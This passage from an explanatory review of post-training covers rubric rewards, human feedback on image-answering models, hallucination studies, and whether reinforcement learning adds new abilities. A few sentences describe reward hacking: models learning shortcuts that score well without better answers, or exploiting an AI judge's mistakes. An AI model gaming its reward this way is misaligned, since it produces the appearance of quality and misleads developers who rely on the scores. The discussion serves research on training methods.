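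reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all criteria

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to advising an emergency call, 2 to asking about other symptoms and 1 to plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 4/6, or 0.67. Unlike a single preference score, the rubric shows which criterion the answer failed. But the reward depends heavily on whether the judge applies the criteria correctly, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes, and on whether the rubric includes everything that matters.

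It isn't clear whether rubrics or comparisons are the better source of rewards. *JudgmentBench* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. It adds that the two methods have been hard to compare directly in expert fields because researchers lacked data in which the same experts both wrote rubrics and compared answers for the same tasks. Developers can also use more than one source of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes several systems that combine model judgements with automatic checks. For example, a program can check the format an instruction asked for while a language model checks the rest.

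Training on an imperfect reward is risky because the model can learn shortcuts that score well without improving the answer. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that reward models, automatic checks and written rules can all leave such shortcuts.

### What people still judge

Companies still collect human comparisons. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic trained that model with both human and AI feedback. In its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution and says it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad behaviour, which is useful because a judge can only penalise faults that appear in the outputs it receives.

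Human experts can also provide the standard for testing automated training. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health prompts with machine-written rubrics, then tested it on 500 others with expert-written rubrics. This is a sensible test of whether the machine-written rubrics reward what experts value. However, the same AI judge applied both sets of rubrics, so the model could have scored well by learning to exploit that judge's mistakes. Experts could check for this by reading some of the answers.

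The DPO study checked GPT-4's judgements of summaries against people's. Rafailov and colleagues first asked GPT-4 only which of two summaries covered the important points better, and found that it preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They then changed the prompt to ask about conciseness too. In one comparison with PPO, DPO won 47 percent of the time under the first prompt, 54 percent under the second, and 58 percent when people judged. The first prompt alone would have made DPO look slightly worse than PPO, and only the human judgements showed that this was wrong.

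## Why do models misreport images, and does human feedback correct it?

A model may misreport an image because its encoder loses a detail, because its language model doesn't use a detail the encoder kept, or because patterns learned from text outweigh what the image shows. Training on human feedback can reduce the errors that arise in the language model, though in some cases it has barely changed how often models hallucinate. It can't restore a detail the encoder has lost, but it can teach the model to respond that it can't tell.

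### A person in every street

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *RLHF-V* that several models, given a picture of a street, report a person whether or not anyone is there. A report that the image doesn't support is called a hallucination. To measure the effect, they took the ten most common objects in each of four kinds of scene and compared how often models falsely reported them in that scene and across all the test images. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, had a hallucination rate for living-room objects of 25.2 percent across all the images and 41.8 percent in living rooms. For OpenAI's GPT-4V, the rates were 8.2 and 19.4 percent.

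The same false sentence can have different causes. The encoder may have produced nearly the same vectors for a coat on a hook as for a person. The vectors may have distinguished the two, but the language model never learned to use them. Or "person" may have been so probable in a description of a street that the vectors had little effect. Researchers can tell these causes apart, at least roughly, by examining the encoder's vectors directly and by changing or removing the image. The last two often occur together, because a language model that doesn't use the image can rely only on which words are probable given the text.

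### Details the encoder loses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), an early study, looked for pairs of images that CLIP represented almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, represented very differently (below 0.6). The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if both its answers were right, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Among the models tested, only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini scored higher than that.

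These failures probably come from CLIP's training on captions, which rarely mention details like which way a dog is facing. Larger encoders of this type, trained on more data, improved on only two of the nine kinds of detail in the study (colour and appearance, and the state an object is in). None of ten encoders tested got more than 4 of 15 orientation pairs right.

However, the study chose its pairs using CLIP's single summary vector, whereas LLaVA receives a separate vector for each image patch, and these may keep details that the summary loses. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) probed the encoder, the projection layer and the final answer separately, so it is better evidence that information is actually lost. It found that encoders captured little about how things are arranged, and that models did worse on spatial questions as a result.

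A strong language model can make up for some weaknesses in the encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) switched off attention between patches in some of CLIP's layers, then tested whether models could still identify object parts. A 13-billion-parameter LLaVA did almost as well as before when the last six layers were altered, but it could not compensate for the same change in the first six, which extract low-level visual features. So a language model can work out from context that a blurry shape is probably a pedal, but it can't recover fine detail that the encoder never extracted.

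### Details the language model ignores

In many cases, the encoder has kept the detail and the answer is still wrong. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared models with a direct readout of their own encoders. In one matching task, for example, a first picture has a marked point and a second has four candidates. The readout picks the candidate whose patch vector is most similar to that of the marked point, without using any language. The full model gets the same pictures as a multiple-choice question. These are the percentages correct with DINOv2 as the encoder:

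| Task | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Same part on two similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Same style of painting | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

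On most of these tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, and sometimes worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full models, because the researchers trained the readout on depth data for the distance question, and only the projection layer in these models had learned to connect pictures with words. But they found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder and the language model to work together.

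Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information disappears. Their readouts still worked on vectors from the projection layer and most layers of the language model, so the information was available almost to the end. Learning a better prompt from 1,000 examples helped only a little. When they trained one component at a time on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time, training the language model usually helped most.

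*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a convincing explanation for part of this, finding that models compare things well when they can name them. The test was again to match a marked item with one of four candidates. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7 percent of the time with familiar shapes such as stars and circles, but only 57.1 percent with random squiggles, even though a readout of its internal vectors reached 86.1 percent on the squiggles. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its squiggle score to 37.7 percent, because it wrote inaccurate descriptions and then relied on them.

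Names also matter in photographs, but less. The same model scored 65.3 percent on object parts with common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and 47.9 percent on parts without them. The readout's score also dropped, from 68.6 to 61.6 percent, so some of the nameless parts were harder to match.

Teaching models made-up names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. Training models directly on the matching task worked even better, and these models appeared to compare the shapes without putting them into words. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from a learned shortcut, not a limit of the architecture.

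Other studies also suggest that models can encode visual information without using it well in their answers. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), models gave poor answers about how steeply a textured surface slants, although a linear probe could read the slant from their vectors almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). The same probe scored only 0.03 on the raw patches, so the slant must have been computed by the encoder rather than the probe. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) improved the accuracy of several model families without any training, by masking the image to highlight the regions that the deeper layers had already singled out.

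### Answers without an image

Expectations can also override a clear picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested this with altered versions of well-known optical illusions. In one such illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal. Lengthening one line makes them actually unequal, but a model that has learned the textbook explanation may still call them equal. Many of the models tested kept their original answer after such changes.

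In the extreme case, models describe images they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, asked leading models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray, without attaching any. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With additional instructions common in evaluations, most of them did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose absent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report similar rates, from 57.3 to 75.0 percent, for 14 models on a much larger set of questions, some with unrelated or blank images.

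These figures show how often models fail to notice a missing or useless image, not how often they misreport an image they do receive. To measure the latter, Asadi and colleagues first had to account for the many test questions that don't require the image. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without it. Random guessing can account for part of this, since a model that gets 75 percent right on four-option questions would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing. The share also varies by model. The study's counts of correct answers imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47 to 55 percent on three of the benchmarks.

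The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of them. The table shows accuracy with the image, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, all questions | GPT-5.1, remaining | Gemini 3 Pro, all questions | Gemini 3 Pro, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0 | 67.1 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
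| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5 | 41.1 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5 | 15.4 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

The remaining questions are those each model had got wrong without the image. With it, the two models still got 27 to 33 percent of them wrong in university subjects and 77 to 85 percent in microscopy. A model that always stuck with what it expected before seeing the image would score close to zero. The image usually led to the right answer in university subjects but rarely in microscopy, where random guessing among five options would have done about as well. Some of these errors probably come from a lack of expertise rather than poor use of the image.

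Some commercial models still struggled with simple visual judgements. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two objects was nearer in pictures with only one depth cue, such as relative size. None of the models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5, did significantly better than chance, and most tended to answer "near". A depth-estimation network that uses no language did better. The commercial models all date from 2025, so their successors may improve on these results.

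Ordinary training on questions about images gives a model surprisingly little reason to use them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that the most a model can gain by using the image is the information that the image adds once the question is known:

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with it = information the image adds

Suppose that people ask about the colour of bananas and 95 percent of the bananas are yellow. A model that ignores the picture and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of

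−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20.

Even reading the colour perfectly can reduce the loss by only this 0.20. If half the bananas were green, it could reduce the loss by 0.69. By the time engineers add vision, the language model already does well on the part of the task that needs no image, and the remaining errors give the visual part little to learn from. People also tend to ask about things that are in the picture, so the training data seldom shows a model when it should decline to answer.

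### Feedback on answers about images

Developers apply RLHF to images by giving the reward model the image along with the question and the answer. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, were the first to do this for a general model that answers questions about images. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither answer had any.

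Sun and colleagues' reward model started from the same network as the model it judged, so it often missed the same errors. Training also favoured longer answers, which tend to contain more false details. They therefore gave the reward model extra facts, usually five human-written captions of the image. If no caption mentions a dog, the reward model can give a lower score to an answer that does. They also penalised longer answers, and wrong answers to questions that had a known answer.

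The study's 7-billion-parameter models show how much each step helped. LLaVA-Bench measures the quality of conversation about images, while MMHal-Bench is a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Higher is better on both:

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| Better demonstrations | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, then RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
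| The same, then RLHF with extra facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Without the extra facts, RLHF improved conversation but did not reduce hallucinations. Better demonstrations accounted for more of the improvement on MMHal-Bench than feedback did. A model can also easily score well on the benchmark by giving short answers. A version whose added demonstrations were all yes-or-no questions scored 2.0 on it, but its LLaVA-Bench score fell to 30.4.

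One of the paper's examples is a question about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, in a picture where nobody is riding it. The original model answered that it was a woman, and the model trained on better demonstrations answered that it was a man. The feedback-trained model had learned to be cautious, but it did not quite reject the false premise. It answered that the motorcycle was parked, but then that the rider could be a man or a woman.

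### Correcting the false phrases

Comparing whole answers is an inefficient way to teach a model which of its claims was false, because one answer may get the clock right and the number of chairs wrong while the other does the opposite. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues therefore had annotators rewrite only the false phrases in about 1,400 answers. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 percent positions and 17 percent numbers.

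A version of DPO then trained the model on pairs of original and corrected answers, giving each token in a corrected phrase five times the weight of other tokens. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, this raises the corrected tokens' share of the total weight from 6 to 25 percent. Training took less than an hour on eight processors.

People then marked the hallucinations in each model's answers to 146 prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind of error:

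| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, the starting model | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Muffin with extra training on answered questions | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4V | 22.6 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 45.9 |

Half of the overall reduction in errors came from extra training on questions with human-written answers. That training reduced errors about numbers but not about objects or positions, so the corrections probably explain the reductions in those two categories. The special weighting added very little, as the two versions of RLHF-V differ by 2 percentage points overall, or about three answers.

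More than half of RLHF-V's answers still contained a hallucination. Typical scenes also raised its hallucination rate by a little over 40 percent, about the same proportion as for LLaVA-1.5. Averaged over the four scenes, RLHF-V's rate rose from 3.9 to 5.6 percent and LLaVA-1.5's from 21.8 to 31.0 percent. Yu and colleagues point out that RLHF-V's increase was only 1.7 points, compared with 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5, but RLHF-V had far fewer hallucinations to begin with. These are two different models rather than one model before and after training, but the figures suggest that feedback made false objects rarer everywhere without making the model much less dependent on what a scene usually contains.

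### A hundred times as much feedback

For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of answers to about 30,000 questions about images, videos and safety. More than 50 annotators worked for two months. They scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers and explained their rankings. Questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average.

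The researchers also used the explanations to train a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score. A reward model trained only on the comparisons ranked all the answers to a question correctly about half the time. Training it to write critiques, using human explanations that GPT-4o had expanded, raised this by 17 points. When the researchers supplied human critiques during the test, accuracy reached about 90 percent. The reward model was evidently good at turning a critique into a score, but worse at finding the faults itself.

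Zhang and colleagues then trained several models with a form of DPO that gives more weight to a pair when the reward model scores its two answers far apart. They kept the image encoder fixed. These are some of the results for LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won in conversation (WildVision) | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Average rate of unsafe behaviour | 40.2% | 13.9% |
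| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Answers with hallucinations (MMHal-Bench) | 38.54% | 38.54% |
| Average score on MMHal-Bench | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Descriptions with an absent object (Object HalBench) | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| Detailed real-world images (MME-RealWorld, English) | 48.4% | 47.0% |

Conversation and safety improved greatly, but the number of MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations stayed at 37 of 96. The average score on that benchmark still rose, probably because the score also depends on how informative the answers are. The paper lists hallucination among the areas of notable improvement, which somewhat overstates the result.

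RLHF-V achieved a much larger reduction with about a hundredth of the data. The studies used different models and judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But a plausible reason for the difference is that RLHF-V's annotators corrected only false claims, whereas an answer in MM-RLHF could win by being more helpful or safer.

Later work tries to depend less on a single learned reward. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) notes that good public reward models for images are scarce and that comparisons involving images are expensive to collect, so it proposes a hybrid reward. Outcome checks like those for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni don't rely on a reward model that could misread images, but they only work for questions with a known answer, not for open-ended tasks such as describing a street.

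### Which errors feedback can repair

If the encoder turns two images into the same vectors, the language model has to give the same answer probabilities for both, however it was trained. Suppose a dog faces left in one image and right in the other. If the model names a direction, it will be right half the time on average across the two images. Feedback can still change whether it guesses. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for "I can't tell", guessing scores −0.5 on average, so training favours "I can't tell". If the reward for a wrong answer is −0.5 instead, guessing averages 0.25 and training favours the guess.

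The model needs a better encoder to tell the two dogs apart, and getting one mostly means changing the pretraining. *Eyes Wide Shut?* mixed DINOv2's vectors with CLIP's and got better answers about visual details. The model got worse at following instructions when DINOv2 supplied too much of the mixture, but placing the two encoders' tokens side by side largely avoided this. Training a network to predict images as well as text, as in *Beyond Language Modeling*, might also help, because the network would have to keep some of the details that captions omit.

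Further training can correct the language model's failure to use visual details. Fu and colleagues needed only 5,000 examples per task, and Shahgir and colleagues got similar results. But both groups trained on correct answers rather than human preferences, and a preference between two long answers gives much less information about which visual detail mattered. The MM-RLHF results fit this explanation fairly well. Reading text improved although the encoder was fixed, so the encoder must already have captured many of the letters. Accuracy on detailed real-world images did not improve, as one would expect if the encoder was the limit, but Zhang and colleagues instead attribute this to the small number of high-resolution images in their data.

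Feedback should work best against false expectations, because annotators can see that the street is empty. RLHF-V's drop in false objects supports this. But annotators can correct only the situations they see, and people who rate answers about pictures presumably always have a picture in front of them. This may be why Claude Opus 4.5 still described images that nobody had sent, despite its feedback training. Developers can add examples with the image missing, in which the right response is to say so, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* does.

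A separate check can also catch these cases. Miah and colleagues use a fixed CLIP encoder to measure how well the question matches the image, and withhold the answer if the match is poor. This cut the rate of unsupported answers to 7.5 percent. The check can detect a blank or unrelated image, but it can't catch a mistake about which way a dog is facing if CLIP can't tell the direction either.

It is hard to tell from a model's output whether it used the image. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the explanations a model gave with an image and without one. Even when the answer is the same both times, the model may have used the image to confirm what it expected. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats a comparison of the two answers only as a proxy, and tests whether a probe can detect from the network's activity that a model answered without using the image. Human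 judges also have trouble telling, so they may reward a right answer that the model reached without the image. This reinforces a habit that can produce wrong answers about other images.

### Image and video generators

Developers can also train image and video generators on preferences. Raters compare two results for the same prompt, typically judging how well each matches it and how good each looks. For video, they may also consider whether the movement is smooth and believable.

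Training video models on human ratings should improve appearance more reliably than physics. Raters will notice a ball that passes through a table, so their feedback can discourage that error. But they can't tell when a ball lands 30 centimetres too far away, so their ratings don't reward the correct landing point, and may favour a sharper video in which the landing point is less accurate.

Sora's videos look realistic but score low on Physics-IQ, which shows that visual realism and physical accuracy can diverge widely. Physics-IQ compared finished models, though, so its results don't show how much preference training contributed to the gap. Researchers could measure that by testing the same generator before and after preference training, using both recordings of real experiments and human raters.

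## Does human feedback training add knowledge, or select from what pretraining supplied?

In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, a conversation with Huang, Sutskever said that the second stage of training tells a network "what it is that we want it to be" and does not teach it new knowledge. The evidence mostly supports him on facts but is more mixed on skills, because some models have learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems that their starting models could not solve in a hundred or more attempts. Those models learned from automatic checks, though, not from human judgements.

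Feedback training can improve a model's answers without adding knowledge. Suppose a base model correctly names the capital of Australia in 30 percent of its answers, and feedback raises this to 95 percent. The fact was already in the network, and feedback selected it. If feedback taught a model to give a right answer that its base model never gave, however often and in whatever way researchers asked, that would be strong evidence against the claim that feedback selects from what pretraining supplied.

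*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually produce any answer. Saying that a model "never" produces an answer therefore has to mean that it doesn't produce it in a set number of attempts, such as 256.

### What the optimum allows

At the optimum of the RLHF objective, an answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. If an answer scores Δ points more than all the alternatives, its odds therefore grow by a factor of e<sup>Δ/β</sup>. This is the effect of a 3-point lead:

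| Probability before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2.5 million |

Feedback makes fairly uncommon answers common, but has little effect on nearly impossible ones. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) makes a similar argument about the KL penalty. It proposes reversing the penalty's direction, so that it runs from the reference model to the trained one, to leave more room for unlikely answers.

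Real training can depart from this picture, partly because the penalty is often much weaker. At the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, a lead of 0.41 points would bring a one-in-a-billion answer to even odds. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a method for training reasoning models with automatic checks, drops the penalty altogether. *DAPO* accepts that RLHF should keep a model close to where it started, but argues that this restriction is unnecessary when a model is learning to reason at length, because the model can move far from its starting point.

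With a weak penalty, the main obstacle is that training can reward only the answers a model produces. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning scored only about eight answers per prompt, so a one-in-a-billion answer would almost certainly never have come up.

Developers can also train in rounds, using the model from each round as the reference model for the next. Ten rounds with a 2-point lead and a β of 1 would multiply an answer's odds by e<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million, and raise its probability from one in a billion to 33 percent. This assumes that every round reaches its optimum, which again requires the model to generate the answer during training.

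The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. If training rewards a model for checking its arithmetic on easy problems, it may also start checking its arithmetic on hard problems it has never solved. This kind of transfer is probably the most realistic way for a modest amount of feedback to produce answers the model almost never gave before.

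### Chat models and their base models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the best-known case for selection in *LIMA* (2023). They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They trained LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens, without human comparisons or reinforcement learning.

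Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged its answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65 percent of the time, and those of GPT-4 43 percent of the time. Adding only 30 example conversations to the training data greatly improved LIMA's conversations. Thirty examples can't contain much of what it takes to hold a conversation, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

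LIMA shows that a good base model needs little further training to answer well. It doesn't show what human feedback would add, because LIMA and the feedback-trained DaVinci003 started from different base models. The comparison between InstructGPT and the same GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations is fairer. InstructGPT clearly won, which shows that feedback can improve answers a lot, whether or not it adds knowledge.

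Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2-7B-chat, a feedback-trained model, with its base model. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model also gave high ranks to "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's size.

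This is good evidence that the facts in those answers came from pretraining, but it doesn't show that feedback changed little. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8 percent is about 16 tokens, and a single "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal. The base model was also given every earlier token the chat model had chosen.

Lin and colleagues then left the base models' parameters unchanged and put three example answers and some general instructions in the prompt. On their tests, this was enough for base models to match or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had supervised training, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which also had human feedback training. The base models evidently already had the abilities they showed with this prompt. But the tests used ordinary requests, and a new ability is more likely to show up on problems that are hard for the base model.

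### Automatic rewards and repeated attempts

Researchers have studied hard problems mainly with automatically checked rewards, because a program can mark thousands of attempts. They use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A problem that a model solves 1 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of 92 percent.

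Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and geometry problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

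Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90 percent on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 percent, but average pass@64 falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For 25 such problems from a school mathematics set, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24, and the trained model to 23.

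Training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every number of attempts. The network could therefore learn to solve more problems, but it did not do so when trained on its own attempts.

Later studies also suggest that reinforcement learning selects from what a model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes models trained on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. On seven kinds of problem, the models earned no reward in about 8,500 attempts at each, so training had nothing to reinforce. Neither a different reward nor more training overcame this limit.

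Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent after reinforcement learning. They had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4 percent, which recovered about nine tenths of the full gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, produced about a third of the gain on its own.

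The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution, which supports the view that training selects from what pretraining supplied, but it needed the trained model to make the other choices. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own first choice at those positions, after the same opening word, the score was only 14.7 percent, so skill at mathematics may depend mostly on a few well-placed choices.

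### Problems that only the trained model solved

Reinforcement learning from automatic checks gets stuck when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why with a common method that compares each attempt with others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

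In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If all the attempts score 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16 attempts.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this problem with partial credit. Their model had to write programs for a puzzle called Manufactoria in a notation the researchers had invented, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. The starting model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, and training that rewarded only complete solutions failed. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed. Complete solutions stayed below 1 percent, but the model now received some reward to learn from. When they switched back to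 the strict reward, the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

This is the clearest case against the idea that reinforcement learning only selects from what pretraining supplied. The experiment doesn't compare the result with a pure base model, because the starting model had already been post-trained, which makes its initial failure more striking. But the new ability was narrow. On other tasks, models trained this way could solve harder versions and combine familiar skills in new ways, though they mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

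Other replies are less decisive:

- Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But in each of three rounds, they first trained the model on about 20 solutions from a stronger model, so the new methods may have come from the teacher.
- NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a small model for about 16,000 processor hours with a β of 0.0001, and periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version. Its score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points. That is a gain in pass@1, which doesn't show whether the starting model could have solved the same puzzles with more attempts.
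- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, 33 problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The comparison began from a model with supervised training on the task.
- In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model that could search for information solved 251 of 300 problems after training and 243 before, with 64 attempts at each. It may have become better at finding facts without storing any more of them.
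- *KARL* (2026), another project on search, reports that its trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. Sixteen is too few to rule out selection, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

Sutskever later described reinforcement learning as closer to practice. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that current models resemble a student who has spent 10,000 hours on competitive programming and knows every technique, but doesn't necessarily do well elsewhere. He also said, based on what people were posting online, that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If so, OpenAI's old argument that the second stage is too small to teach much no longer applies to reinforcement learning at that scale.

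Human feedback could in principle teach language models new skills, though none of these results shows it doing so. A person can prefer the less bad of two failed attempts, which gives the model the kind of partial credit that Sun and colleagues had to build. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot learned backflips from human comparisons without any pretraining. Sutskever's claim is best read as describing how developers use feedback on language models, not as a limit on what feedback can do.

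### Teaching a model unfamiliar facts

Human comparisons are a poor way to teach facts because they carry so little information. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine answers, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if every one of InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings had covered nine answers, together they would have held at most 76 kilobytes, about as much as 13,000 words of plain text. Most of that would have concerned tone, length and relevance. (A reward model could also pass on facts from its own pretraining, but it can reward only facts that the model being trained happens to state.)

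The demonstrations written by contractors are a more likely source of new facts, because they state facts explicitly. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this kind of training on questions that a model had to answer from memory. They varied the share of examples containing facts that the model did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its hallucinations increased in proportion to the number of unfamiliar examples it had learned.

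A follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), separates the effect of training on new facts from the effect of training in general. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93 percent. Then it began to learn the new facts, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable.

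One possible reason is that the model applies the new answers too widely. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Another explanation is that the model learns a habit of guessing. If a contractor's answer names an obscure author the model knows nothing about, the model learns to name someone confidently whenever it gets that kind of question.

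These experiments contradict Sutskever if he meant that later training can't teach facts at all, but they support the practical advice to teach facts mostly during pretraining. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect and studies how to match the training examples to what a model already knows. All of this work concerns supervised examples. Training on comparisons between a model's own answers should cause less of the problem, because it doesn't introduce facts from outside.

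### Would a richer world representation make feedback more effective?

Sutskever told Smith in an interview that a model with multimodal understanding learns more about people and their condition, so it can better understand its task and what people want.

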